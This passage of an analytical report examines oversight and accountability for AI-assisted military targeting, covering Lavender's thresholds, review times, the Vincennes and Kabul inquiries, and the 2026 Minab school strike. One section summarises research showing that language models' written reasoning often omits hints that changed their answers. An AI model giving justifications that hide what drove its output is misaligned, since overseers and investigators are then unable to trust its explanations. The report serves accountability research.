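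The officers' account also has weaknesses. The 20-second review and the lowered threshold rest mainly on B., though four sources gave the figure of 37,000. The dates are also hard to reconcile, because the army reportedly approved automatic use of the lists after about two weeks, but another officer said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only the first week or two. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think it likely that the claim about officers having only seconds to decide was wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If so, the threshold matters even more than the length of the review. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

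### What 90 per cent can mean

Staff drew the sample from people Lavender had already selected, so the 90 per cent is presumably its precision, meaning that nine in ten of those selected met the checkers' standard. The figure cannot sensibly be accuracy across all of Gaza's residents, because so few of them were militants that software could be 90 per cent accurate by flagging nobody.

The standard used in the check is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks. Elsewhere, +972 describes the other 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing, which is a different standard. If the checkers counted an affiliated police officer as a correct result, the share of lawful targets was lower than 90 per cent. The check also concerned names on a list. Even when a name is correct, the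 army can locate the wrong man if the listed man has given away the phone it is tracking.

A sample of several hundred people is large enough to give a useful estimate of precision. If the system identified 270 out of 300 people correctly, its true precision at that threshold was probably between about 86 and 93 per cent. But the estimate applies only to that threshold. Suppose that 10,000 people score above 80 and that 90 per cent of them are militants. The army then lowers the threshold to 70, which adds another 10,000 people, half of them militants. Precision across the whole list falls to 70 per cent, and the number of people wrongly listed rises from 1,000 to 6,000. These figures are invented, but the pattern is the same as in the example of the 1,000 vehicles on the road.

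Precision can fall even if nobody changes the threshold. People in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, according to one of the officers, so the patterns the software had learned became less dependable. Attacks also kill militants, so civilians make up a growing share of the people still being rated. An army that checked a sample in October would need to check another by November, and a new one each time it changed the threshold or its definition of an operative.

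An error rate of 10 per cent across all 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes, but this estimate could be too low or too high. The list may have reached its peak size at a lower threshold than the one tested, in which case there would be more mistakes. The army also did not attack everyone on the list, so the estimate could overstate how many people were attacked by mistake.

### How long the reviews would take

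Reviewing a thousand proposals takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each and 500 hours at 30 minutes each. The table also shows two rates in between.

| Time for each proposal | Time for 1,000 proposals | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 0.7 |
| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 10.4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 62.5 |

The figure of 86 seconds per strike comes from War on the Rocks, which divides a day by the roughly 1,000 strikes that US forces carried out in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. It assumes that one person or team takes every decision in turn. Twenty-one teams working in parallel around the clock could spend half an hour on each decision. The figure also leaves out any checks that planners completed before the war began, so it measures the pace of the strikes, not how long anyone deliberated.

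Reviewing 37,000 people for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. That would be difficult for an army at war, but possible. Lack of time seems to have been only part of the reason for such short checks. B. spoke of dozens a day, and 60 reviews of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, although he may have had many other duties. Another officer told +972 Magazine that it was not worth investing "manpower and time" in a junior militant. By his account, commanders had accepted a margin of error, and reviewers worked accordingly.

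Lowering the threshold makes the reviewers' job harder because it sends them more candidates, and the additional ones are the most doubtful and need the longest look. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they have less time for each candidate.

### Limits on volume

An armed force can set the time for each review first and let that determine how many proposals go forward. Twenty reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases, at half an hour a case, can handle 240 cases a day. If the software produces 1,000 proposals a day, the strongest 240 go forward and the rest wait. Commanders who want more targets have to supply more reviewers, because a lower threshold would only lengthen the queue.

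This is slower, but the ICRC points out that military practice already recognises "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. *War on the Rocks* argues that Western forces cannot both keep their present form of oversight and exploit AI at full speed, and proposes redesigning oversight with more help from AI. That may work for gathering precedents or flagging political risks, but a person who is supposed to judge each target still needs time. A daily limit suits planned attacks on buildings or suspected militants but makes no sense for a ship under missile attack.

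More time helps a reviewer only if there is further information to examine, such as the second source that the ICRC wants users to have. Spending half an hour on the same blurred picture and score would add little. For Lavender, a second source might have been recent evidence of who was carrying the phone.

### Planted test cases

An approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention, because approving 98 per cent of proposals could mean either that the software is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped looking. Managers can find out by secretly adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security tests its screeners this way, using X-ray machines that insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage.

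If a team catches 60 planted errors without a miss, its managers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about one in twenty errors of that kind. At ten planted errors a day, the test takes six days. Frequent tests may also keep reviewers alert by making errors common enough to expect.

The planted cases have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and managers can plant only the kinds of mistake they already know about. A team that rejects every school bus labelled as a tank may still approve a police officer labelled as a militant. The software must also cancel an approved test case before it reaches anyone who can fire. For crews who watch automatic weapons, a simulator is safer than a live screen. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, and that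 testing should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system, Military Times reported.

### An independent second review

If one reviewer wrongly approves 30 per cent of false identifications, and a second has the same error rate but makes mistakes independently, only 9 per cent will get past both. But real reviewers are seldom independent. A second reviewer who sees the same picture and score, as well as the first reviewer's approval, may catch almost none of the errors the first missed.

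A second piece of software can make the same mistakes as the first, too. On 191 of 1,199 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight versions of the model gave the same answer, and it differed from the human coders' answer. Those versions ran on a single underlying model, so software with different training data and a different sensor might do better. An armed force would have to test that before relying on such software.

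Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation. In a study by other researchers, similar measures reduced over-reliance on AI in planning healthy meals. However, Holbrook's participants recorded an answer first and still reversed it in most cases when the robot disagreed. A stronger rule would keep the reviewer's first answer on record and send any disagreement with the software to another person, who knows neither the score nor which answer came from the machine. This takes extra staff and time, so it would be sensible to reserve it for cases where the possible target is a person or an object with civilian uses, because appearance is a poor guide to status in those cases.

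### Permission to change the threshold

None of these reviews would reliably reveal that an army had lowered its threshold when it was short of targets. The simplest protection is to prevent the unit that needs the targets from lowering the threshold itself. A more senior commander would have to approve any reduction, based on a signed request stating the old and new thresholds, the reason and the duration. Officers would be more reluctant to give a shortage of targets as the reason if they had to sign the request.

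A signature alone could become another rubber stamp, especially if the senior commander is the one demanding targets. A request to lower the threshold should therefore include new evidence about the people it would add. In the invented example, checkers would draw 300 people from those scoring between 70 and 80 and spend half an hour on each. This would take 150 hours and show that only about half of them were militants, which would not be visible in another sample from the whole list.

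Fixed thresholds need checking too, because conditions change. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the same congressional commission that the Pentagon should check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. Without such checks, commanders would be comparing the software's scores with the opinions of reviewers who had already seen those scores.

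Human supervision of an autonomous weapon depends mainly on who may set or change the threshold, because once the weapon is searching there is no queue of proposed targets to limit and no second reviewer to consult. The commander who signs for a threshold of 0.95 approves every attack the weapon will make at that setting, and should see the test results for the valley, season and sensor involved before launch.

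## Do machine records explain an attack better than human accounts?

After an attack on the wrong target, investigators can use data recorded at the time and the accounts of the people involved. Defenders of machine identification expect the recorded data to explain the attack better. The most detailed public comparison of the two comes from the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose computers tracked aircraft but left the crew to identify them. On 3 July 1988, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying about 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

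### What the *Vincennes* tapes settled

The airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. Two missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff. A naval laboratory in Virginia then used the tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second.

| | Ship's data | Reports from members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
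| Height | Climbed steadily to 13,500 feet | Descended, to between about 6,000 and 8,000 feet in most accounts |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder, which answers radio queries with a code | Only Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | None, because the system could not identify types | F-14 fighter |

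The airliner was almost certainly climbing, as the tapes recorded. The ship's radar and the height signal from the airliner's transponder both showed the climb. Sailors on the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, also remembered it climbing, as did some of the crew of *Vincennes*.

The tapes also explained the false memory of an air controller on *Vincennes*, who remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, six miles from the ship. The tapes recorded that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the aircraft fell towards the sea. He had apparently remembered a real reading but placed it at the wrong moment, which investigators could hardly have discovered by questioning him.

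The first official statements relied on the ship's reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found it was climbing and inside the corridor. Without the tapes, the inquiry would have had to weigh one ship's witnesses against another's.

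### What the tapes left open

The false transponder code shows why a missing entry in a log can mislead. The ship's main computer kept only signals that it had matched to a tracked aircraft, but a separate indicator could display unmatched ones. An operator could therefore have seen a Mode II signal that was not recorded on the tapes. Several sailors remembered one, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, accepted that the indicator had received it once.

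The tapes suggested where the reply came from. A sailor had selected the airliner on his console for almost 90 seconds, but the area his indicator was querying stayed over Bandar Abbas instead of following the aircraft. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, and weather conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The explanation is convincing, though nobody identified the aircraft that replied. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that another sailor looked for the flight in a published schedule and missed it. The room was dark, the airliner was late and the airports were in different time zones.

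The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer whose console displayed a steady climb. Fogarty consulted Navy medical staff and suggested that stress had led him to distort the data to fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking, an effect known as "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty's simpler explanation was that the petty officer may have called out the distance, which was falling, and others took it for the height, or that he may have confused the two figures himself. The ship taped many radio circuits, but the inquiry's list of them does not include the internal circuit he used. Investigators had to rely on what people remembered him saying.

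The tapes contain another clue about why *Vincennes* later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots. American and allied ships shared a numbering system for aircraft, in which the airliner was briefly 4474 before it became 4131. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when the strike aircraft's speed was 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link, because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. He did not say whether anyone in the control room had used the old number by mistake. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and the tapes cannot show why the operator called up that aircraft's details.

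The machine record was least complete for the most senior officers. The tapes recorded button presses at many consoles, including an officer's repeated failure to complete the firing sequence. But technicians could not extract data from the display system that Captain Rogers and two senior officers used, so the inquiry could not determine what they had called up. The large screen in front of Rogers could not show height in real time, and he relied on what his officers told him. One officer testified that he had warned Rogers of a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) and that Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge it, a gesture the tapes could not record.

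The tapes also did not settle how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe, who had the same data, thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings.

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. That supports the defenders' view that saved data is more reliable than a frightened crew. But people made the identification on *Vincennes* and the machine recorded the data behind it, so the case does not show that a machine's identification is easier to trace than a human's. An armed force can install such a recorder whether officers or software identify the targets.

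A force can save every intermediate number in an image classifier, though it may not be able to interpret those numbers. That is still a fuller record than the petty officer could leave, because no equipment could save what happened in his head between seeing his screen and speaking.

### What people wrote down in Iraq and Syria

Human decisions can also leave records made at the time. Azmat Khan (2021), reporting for The New York Times, obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential Pentagon assessments of possible civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Those she obtained contain intelligence, descriptions of video and, in some cases, the typed chat between aircrews and the people directing them.

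One chat is from a strike in East Mosul on 13 January 2017. The crew described a man on a roof with a rifle beside him and others running in and out of a building. Someone typed a count of the men, women and children seen there, which the Pentagon later redacted. Clearance to attack followed. Several strikes flattened the building. Then, as men got into a van nearby, someone typed "looks like children as well". Qusay Saad's family and two others had been sheltering in the building.

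The chat records the order of events and what people thought worth typing. It does not show whether anyone had searched the video for children before the strike, or whether someone saw them and failed to mention it. According to Khan, civilians were visible in the footage in other cases, but analysts missed them or nobody passed on the information.

The military judged 216 of the 1,311 allegations credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. It rejected the other 1,095, often because it found no record of a strike at that place and time or considered the evidence too vague or weak. Officials also regularly dismissed claims because the video showed no bodies in the rubble, though the footage was often too short to tell. Investigators who treat a record of the attack as complete can therefore reject claims that are true.

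Investigators interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. Khan's team visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. The basic facts in the files often matched what the team found, but survivors' accounts were often very different from what the military had concluded from the air. Near the Syrian village of Tokhar, for example, the military had reported killing 85 fighters in 2016. Khan found that the strike had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers.

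Outsiders raised these allegations more often than the military did. The monitoring group Airwars (2023) likewise reports that it had referred many of the deaths that the American-led coalition later admitted. Neither source gives the share of errors that the military would have missed without outside help. But if a force reviews an attack only after someone complains, errors that nobody reports will stay in its records.

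Before a strike in Ramadi in November 2015, analysts saw a man dragging "an unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. Reviewers later watched the footage on a 62-inch television and saw that the object was a small person, a child whom the strike had killed. They could correct the analysts' description only because the video had been saved and they watched it again on a better screen.

### The Kabul strike

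On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten members of one family, including Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. Khan recounts that American officials said the strike had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives until a New York Times investigation found that it had killed the family instead. The newspaper later obtained 66 partly redacted pages of the military's inquiry, which Airwars quotes.

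The military's investigators could reconstruct much of the reasoning by interviewing people. One official said that the driver, Ahmadi, had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", and that this had contributed to the decision to strike. The Times found that this was normal for Ahmadi, whose work included collecting water for aid distribution. The official's reason was mistaken, but others could check it, and critics of machine identification see this as the advantage of stated reasons.

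The drone's video was of limited help because trees and a courtyard overhang restricted the view, and the inquiry noted that the feed had made it harder to identify civilians. A service member described the explosions after the strike as "massive", which at first seemed to confirm that there had been a bomb in the car. Officials later thought a propane or gas tank was a more likely cause. The service member's description was still useful after the first interpretation had failed. A file containing only the words "secondary explosives confirmed" would have preserved the mistake without the evidence against it.

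*Vincennes* had the correct height in its data, but the crew misreported it. In Kabul, much of what the investigators needed was never recorded. A more complete log of the drone's video would not have explained what Ahmadi was loading or why, so investigators needed accounts from people who knew him.

### What an adequate record would contain

If the software uses machine learning, the record has to cover the model as well as the sensors and the people. The table lists what investigators would need for a single identification, using the earlier invented example of a bus that the software mistook for a tank.

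| What to save | In the case of the bus | What investigators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | The original frame from 14:02 and the frames around it | Whether a better view was available |
| Model and software version | The exact files and settings | Whether testers had approved this version |
| Threshold and who set it | 0.80, with a name, a date and the reason | Who accepted the expected errors |
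| Score | "Tank", 0.87 | Whether the software followed its own threshold |
| Rejected alternatives | "Bus", 0.09 | Whether the correct label was a close second |
| What the operator saw, and for how long | A small cropped image marked "tank", for six seconds | Whether the operator could have noticed the windows |
| Action taken | "Approve", with the time and the user's identity | Who acted, and in what order |

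The raw data and the operator's display need separate entries because the operator may not have been able to see everything the sensor captured. In the Ramadi case, a large television revealed what the camera had captured, but to judge whether the original analysts should have recognised a child, investigators would have to see the picture at the size and quality the analysts had. On *Vincennes*, the equivalent record of what the captain saw was missing.

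The scores for other objects matter as well as those for other labels. If the software gave the bus 0.87 and a real tank behind it 0.78, and the threshold lay between the two, the operator saw only the bus. A record of both scores would show an investigator that the threshold had hidden the tank, and that the operator might have noticed the mistake by comparing the two vehicles.

All these entries also need a common clock. Fogarty had to estimate the times of some events, so parts of his timeline may be in the wrong order. If the clocks in the targeting software and the radio recorder differ by 20 seconds, investigators may be unable to tell whether a warning about a bus came before or after the operator pressed "approve".

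An autonomous weapon has no operator at the moment of attack, so its record has to include the decision to launch it. Investigators would need to know who activated the weapon, what target profile and search area that person chose, and what information about civilians was available at the time. The weapon would also have to transmit its data before impact or store it somewhere that survives, because the explosion would otherwise destroy the record of how it identified the target.

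### What running the model again can show

Investigators who rerun the model on the original image should first check that the bus scores 0.87 again. If it scores 0.62, the record is incomplete or wrong, or the result varies from run to run. If the score is the same, they can edit the image to look for the cause of the error.

Finding the cause can be hard because more than one feature may be enough to produce the error. Suppose the bus carried a long pole on its roof that resembled a gun barrel and cast a shadow that resembled tank tracks. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.87 because the other is still there, while removing both lowers it to 0.20. An investigator who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Ten suspicious features have 1,024 possible combinations, and the investigator may not have thought of the features that caused the error.

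Editing an image can introduce new errors. If someone paints over the pole and leaves a smooth grey patch, the patch itself may change the model's output because no roof in the training images had one. A careful investigator would try several realistic edits, or find other photographs of buses with and without poles. Even perfect edits would not reveal passengers the camera missed.

A quicker method produces a heat map of the image. Software calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. In the example, the map might leave both the pole and the shadow uncoloured, because a tiny change to either would have no effect while the other kept the score high.

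A heat map shows where the software was sensitive but not what it detected there. A bright patch on the roof could mean the pole, the mud or the contrast between the roof and the road. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found a more serious problem. They replaced the values that image classifiers had learned with random ones, so the classifiers could no longer recognise anything. Some methods still produced very similar maps, apparently because they mostly traced the edges of objects, though other methods passed the test.

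An officer could therefore see a neat outline of a vehicle and assume that the software had recognised it for sensible reasons, even though almost any model would have produced the same outline. Heat maps are more useful for suggesting what to test next. If the brightest area is a time stamp in the corner of the picture, an investigator can remove the time stamp and rerun the model.

### Rules, learned patterns and language models

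How much investigators can learn from the software depends heavily on its type. In a rule-based system, engineers write the conditions for each identification, such as a speed range and an angle of descent. The British inquiry into the Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado could therefore examine the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. In such a system, a log of which conditions the aircraft met almost fully explains the output.

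An image classifier is a statistical system that combines many thousands of learned values, none of which has a plain meaning like "descending steeply". Investigators can repeat its calculation exactly and still not find a step that explains why it classified a bus as a tank.

According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa, a former American military officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers at a congressional human rights commission on 16 September 2026 to look beyond how autonomous a system is. He said they should also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said that small changes in the input can substantially change a statistical system's output, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a more complex system reached a recommendation.

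If small changes matter, as Chapa observes, a compressed screenshot of the bus cannot replace the original frame, because the model might score the two differently. Some audits are still possible despite his second observation. An auditor who cannot explain the 0.87 can check whether testers had approved the model for snow, whether the commander had authorised a threshold of 0.80 and whether the operator had time to look. These checks can show that people used the system improperly. But if everyone followed the rules and the software still selected a bus, the auditor may be unable to say why.

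Large language models, such as the one Maven reportedly ran during the war with Iran, add a difficulty because they can write their own explanations. Such a model could draft a paragraph justifying a target, citing images and intercepted calls. The paragraph would look much like an analyst's reasoning, and an investigator might treat it the same way.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, gives good grounds for caution. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint that had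 prompted it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues found a related problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then separately asked the same question with the two reversed. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The arguments could not both be sound, but someone who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

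These experiments show that a model's written explanation can be fluent and relevant while omitting something that changed the answer. The research on hiring managers suggests that human explanations can have the same fault. The percentages are not estimates for current military systems, because the experiments used ordinary questions rather than intelligence files and companies have since replaced the models.

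Investigators could also adapt Chen's method to examine a language model's target recommendation. Suppose a commander had added a note saying that a building was probably an enemy headquarters, and the model's justification cited only satellite images. Investigators could run the model 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the model recommended the building 90 times with the note and 30 times without, and assuming the note never made a recommendation less likely, about 30 of the 90 recommendations would have appeared anyway and the other 60 depended on the note.

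That would be strong evidence that the written justification was incomplete, but it would not show whether the original recommendation was among the 30 or the 60. As with any rerun, investigators would need the full original input, including the model's instructions, every document it received and the results of any searches it made.

### Which evidence answers which question

An inquiry usually has to establish what happened, what the attackers knew, why they or their software selected the target, and who is accountable. Neither machine records nor human accounts are better evidence for all four.

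| Question | Data saved by equipment | Accounts from people |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Best for times, positions, settings and button presses | Best for what the sensors missed, such as who was in a house |
| What did the attackers know? | Shows what was on their screens, if someone saved it | Needed to learn what they noticed, heard and believed |
| Why was this the target? | Close to complete for written rules, partial for learned patterns | Gives reasons that others can check, though they may not be the real ones |
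| Who is answerable? | Can identify who set a threshold or approved a target | Needed to judge intent, knowledge and care |

A human account can be especially valuable when someone decides not to fire. The hearing at which Chapa testified opened with an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Video would have shown gunfire from a car, and only Ellison could explain why he had not treated it as an attack. But nobody can fully verify his account, because no one else saw exactly what he saw in the man's face.

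The last question in the table depends on rules and institutions as much as on evidence. Fogarty had unusually good data and found no negligent or culpable conduct by American naval personnel. A memorandum published with his report directed Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure. None of the assessments Khan obtained contained a finding of wrongdoing either, and in many cases the command that approved the strike also examined it. A military spokesman told her that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, is not in itself a reason for discipline.

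In the case of the bus, a log could show which officer set the threshold at 0.80 and when. A court or an inquiry would still have to find out whether he had seen the test results for that kind of road, whether a superior had pressed him for more targets and what he understood 0.80 to mean. Some of this may be in emails and test reports. Someone would have to question him about the rest and compare his answers with the log.

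## Are the records kept, connected and disclosed?

An inquiry can compare an officer's answers with a log only if somebody kept the log, linked it to the files on the target and let the inquiry read it. American air strikes since 2017 provide the best public evidence of whether this happens. People ordered these attacks with the help of decision-support software.

### No way of knowing

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away, according to his family. That month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to find threats. Airwars describes this as the first such public statement about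 particular American strikes.

The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence, which did not explain the strike. In 2026 Airwars and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first said that after an internal investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

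Both answers could be true, but only if the first means very little. If a case file has no entry for the software that proposed a target, investigators will find no sign of AI whether or not anyone used it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

The missing entry could be a short one that names the software that detected or proposed the target, or states that none did. Vice Admiral Whitworth of NGA said in 2025 that his agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. The disclosure will help an inquiry only if it is copied into the target file along with the information. If an analyst retypes a location from a report that carries the disclosure into a list that doesn't, the list won't show that the location came from a product made with AI.

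If the military knew whether software proposed the car, it would also know which mistake to correct. If the car was a lawful target and the software identified it correctly, the attackers failed to notice or allow for the man beside it. The mistake was in the identification if it was the wrong car. Neither the letter nor the spokesperson's answers show which happened.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told Bloomberg that there were two Tomahawk cruise missiles, though early reports had described only one. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval installation, on land that had once been part of the same compound.

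Sources disagree on the death toll. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who said at least 168 people were killed, more than 100 of them under 12. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165 civilians killed. Iranian state media later counted 168 children alone, plus 14 teachers. Amnesty International put the toll at 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg reported 123 children killed.

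American databases still listed the site as military. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg reported that the walls and entrances were completed slightly later, by 2017. A 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's findings.

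In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and in 2020 Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies.

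Three people told CNN that the military's system for developing targets also carried more general alerts that much of the intelligence on Iran was years old and needed checking. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american care a dus la moartea a peste 160*, a Romanian account of CNN's report, says that a senior officer had to approve a target based on such intelligence before it could go on the strike list. Senior commanders gave that approval, and two of the sources said they did so to save time. Analysts had updated the records for mobile targets and the sites they considered most dangerous, such as missile positions, but had not reached many of the fixed targets. CENTCOM declined to comment on this account, citing the investigation.

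| Information that could have prevented the strike | Where it was | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and separate entrance, visible by 2016 | Satellite images | The target record stayed the same |
| The analyst's note of 2019 | An intelligence tool with no link to the target database | It never reached the commanders |
| The school's own website and social media | The public internet | Nobody added the school to the target database |
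| Warning that the record was out of date | The system for developing targets | Senior commanders approved the target anyway, by CNN's account |

### What a threshold could not catch

Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that the strike on the school "almost definitely" used coordinates supplied in advance, though he had no inside knowledge of it. If he is right, a higher confidence threshold for image recognition would not have saved the school, because such an attack does not depend on software recognising an object on the day.

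Suppose planners had run recognition software over the site anyway, and it had reported "building" with a score of 0.99. The label would have been right, but a threshold on that score could not test whether the building was a lawful target. That depended on the database entry listing it as Revolutionary Guard property.

Software that compares old and new images might have done better, because the wall and the entrance were visible changes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. By common practice, anyone who noticed an anomaly would have sent the target for this kind of computer comparison, but it is not known whether anyone did. The order is awkward, because a person has to suspect a change before the software looks for one. An armed force could instead run the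 comparison on every fixed target, but this would also need a threshold, and a low one would send a target back for review whenever a new shed appeared.

A link between the two databases would have been a more direct remedy. With the 2019 note attached to the site's entry, the system could have held the target until somebody looked at the playground and either removed the school from the list or explained why it should stay. The note was also more useful than the warning about age because it concerned a single building. CNN's sources said that many of the targets relied on information more than ten years old. If, hypothetically, 700 of 1,000 records carried the same warning, commanders could not hold them all back without abandoning the plan, and they would be tempted to clear them as a batch.

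Even a linked note can be overruled, as the warnings apparently were, so overruling one has to require more than a senior officer's approval. The rule could require a current image or a second source, and the name of whoever accepted the risk.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomalies. Public maps can be wrong, and an enemy could list a false school to protect a barracks, but an unnecessary review is much less serious than missing a real school.

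### People, software or both

Two explanations of the strike have appeared, six months apart. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one chosen in advance, and had probably come from a list that CENTCOM has built over decades and that military lawyers review. By their account, analysts had missed the changes in the images or failed to enter what the public record showed. Albergotti argued that software was unlikely to make this error and that an internet search could have prevented it.

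Bloomberg's September account is somewhat stronger evidence because its sources were officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation, though they too were describing an unpublished report. According to Hindustan Times' summary of the account, they also blamed faulty intelligence and dated imagery. They added that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

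Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. After the attack, it built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. The company and the investigators could both be right if the software did everything it was sold to do, but its users wrongly believed it also performed another check.

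In Minab, staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. This over-reliance differs from that in the drone experiments, where people gave way to the machine's answer. A screen can look the same whether the software checked and found nothing or did not check at all. A useful log therefore has to list the checks the software ran on each target as well as their results.

Such a log might also resolve a conflict between press accounts. CNN's sources said that the warnings existed and that commanders set them aside, whereas Bloomberg's said that staff were waiting for Maven to raise them. The alerts may have appeared in the older target databases but not carried over into Maven, so that different people saw different screens. Or one set of sources may be mistaken or protecting somebody. The log would show which record each person opened and what it displayed.

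The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that there is no public evidence that AI chose the school by itself. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target. According to Military Times, the language model inside Maven drafts a legal justification for each strike. If it drafted one for Minab from the same database entry, the text could have been fluent and internally consistent but wrong about what the building was. Investigators would still want that text, because it could show what the approving officers had read.

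In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) says she thinks the argument over AI is a distraction. She blames a poor process for selecting targets and the dismantling of the offices meant to reduce civilian deaths. CNN and Bloomberg report that the CENTCOM team responsible for this had shrunk from ten people to one, and Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Her argument about responsibility is persuasive, since people decided to cut the staff and to trust the entry. But the software's role still affects the remedy, because an armed force whose officers misunderstand what a program checks needs to change the program or the training, even if it restores every post.

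### An investigation that stayed closed

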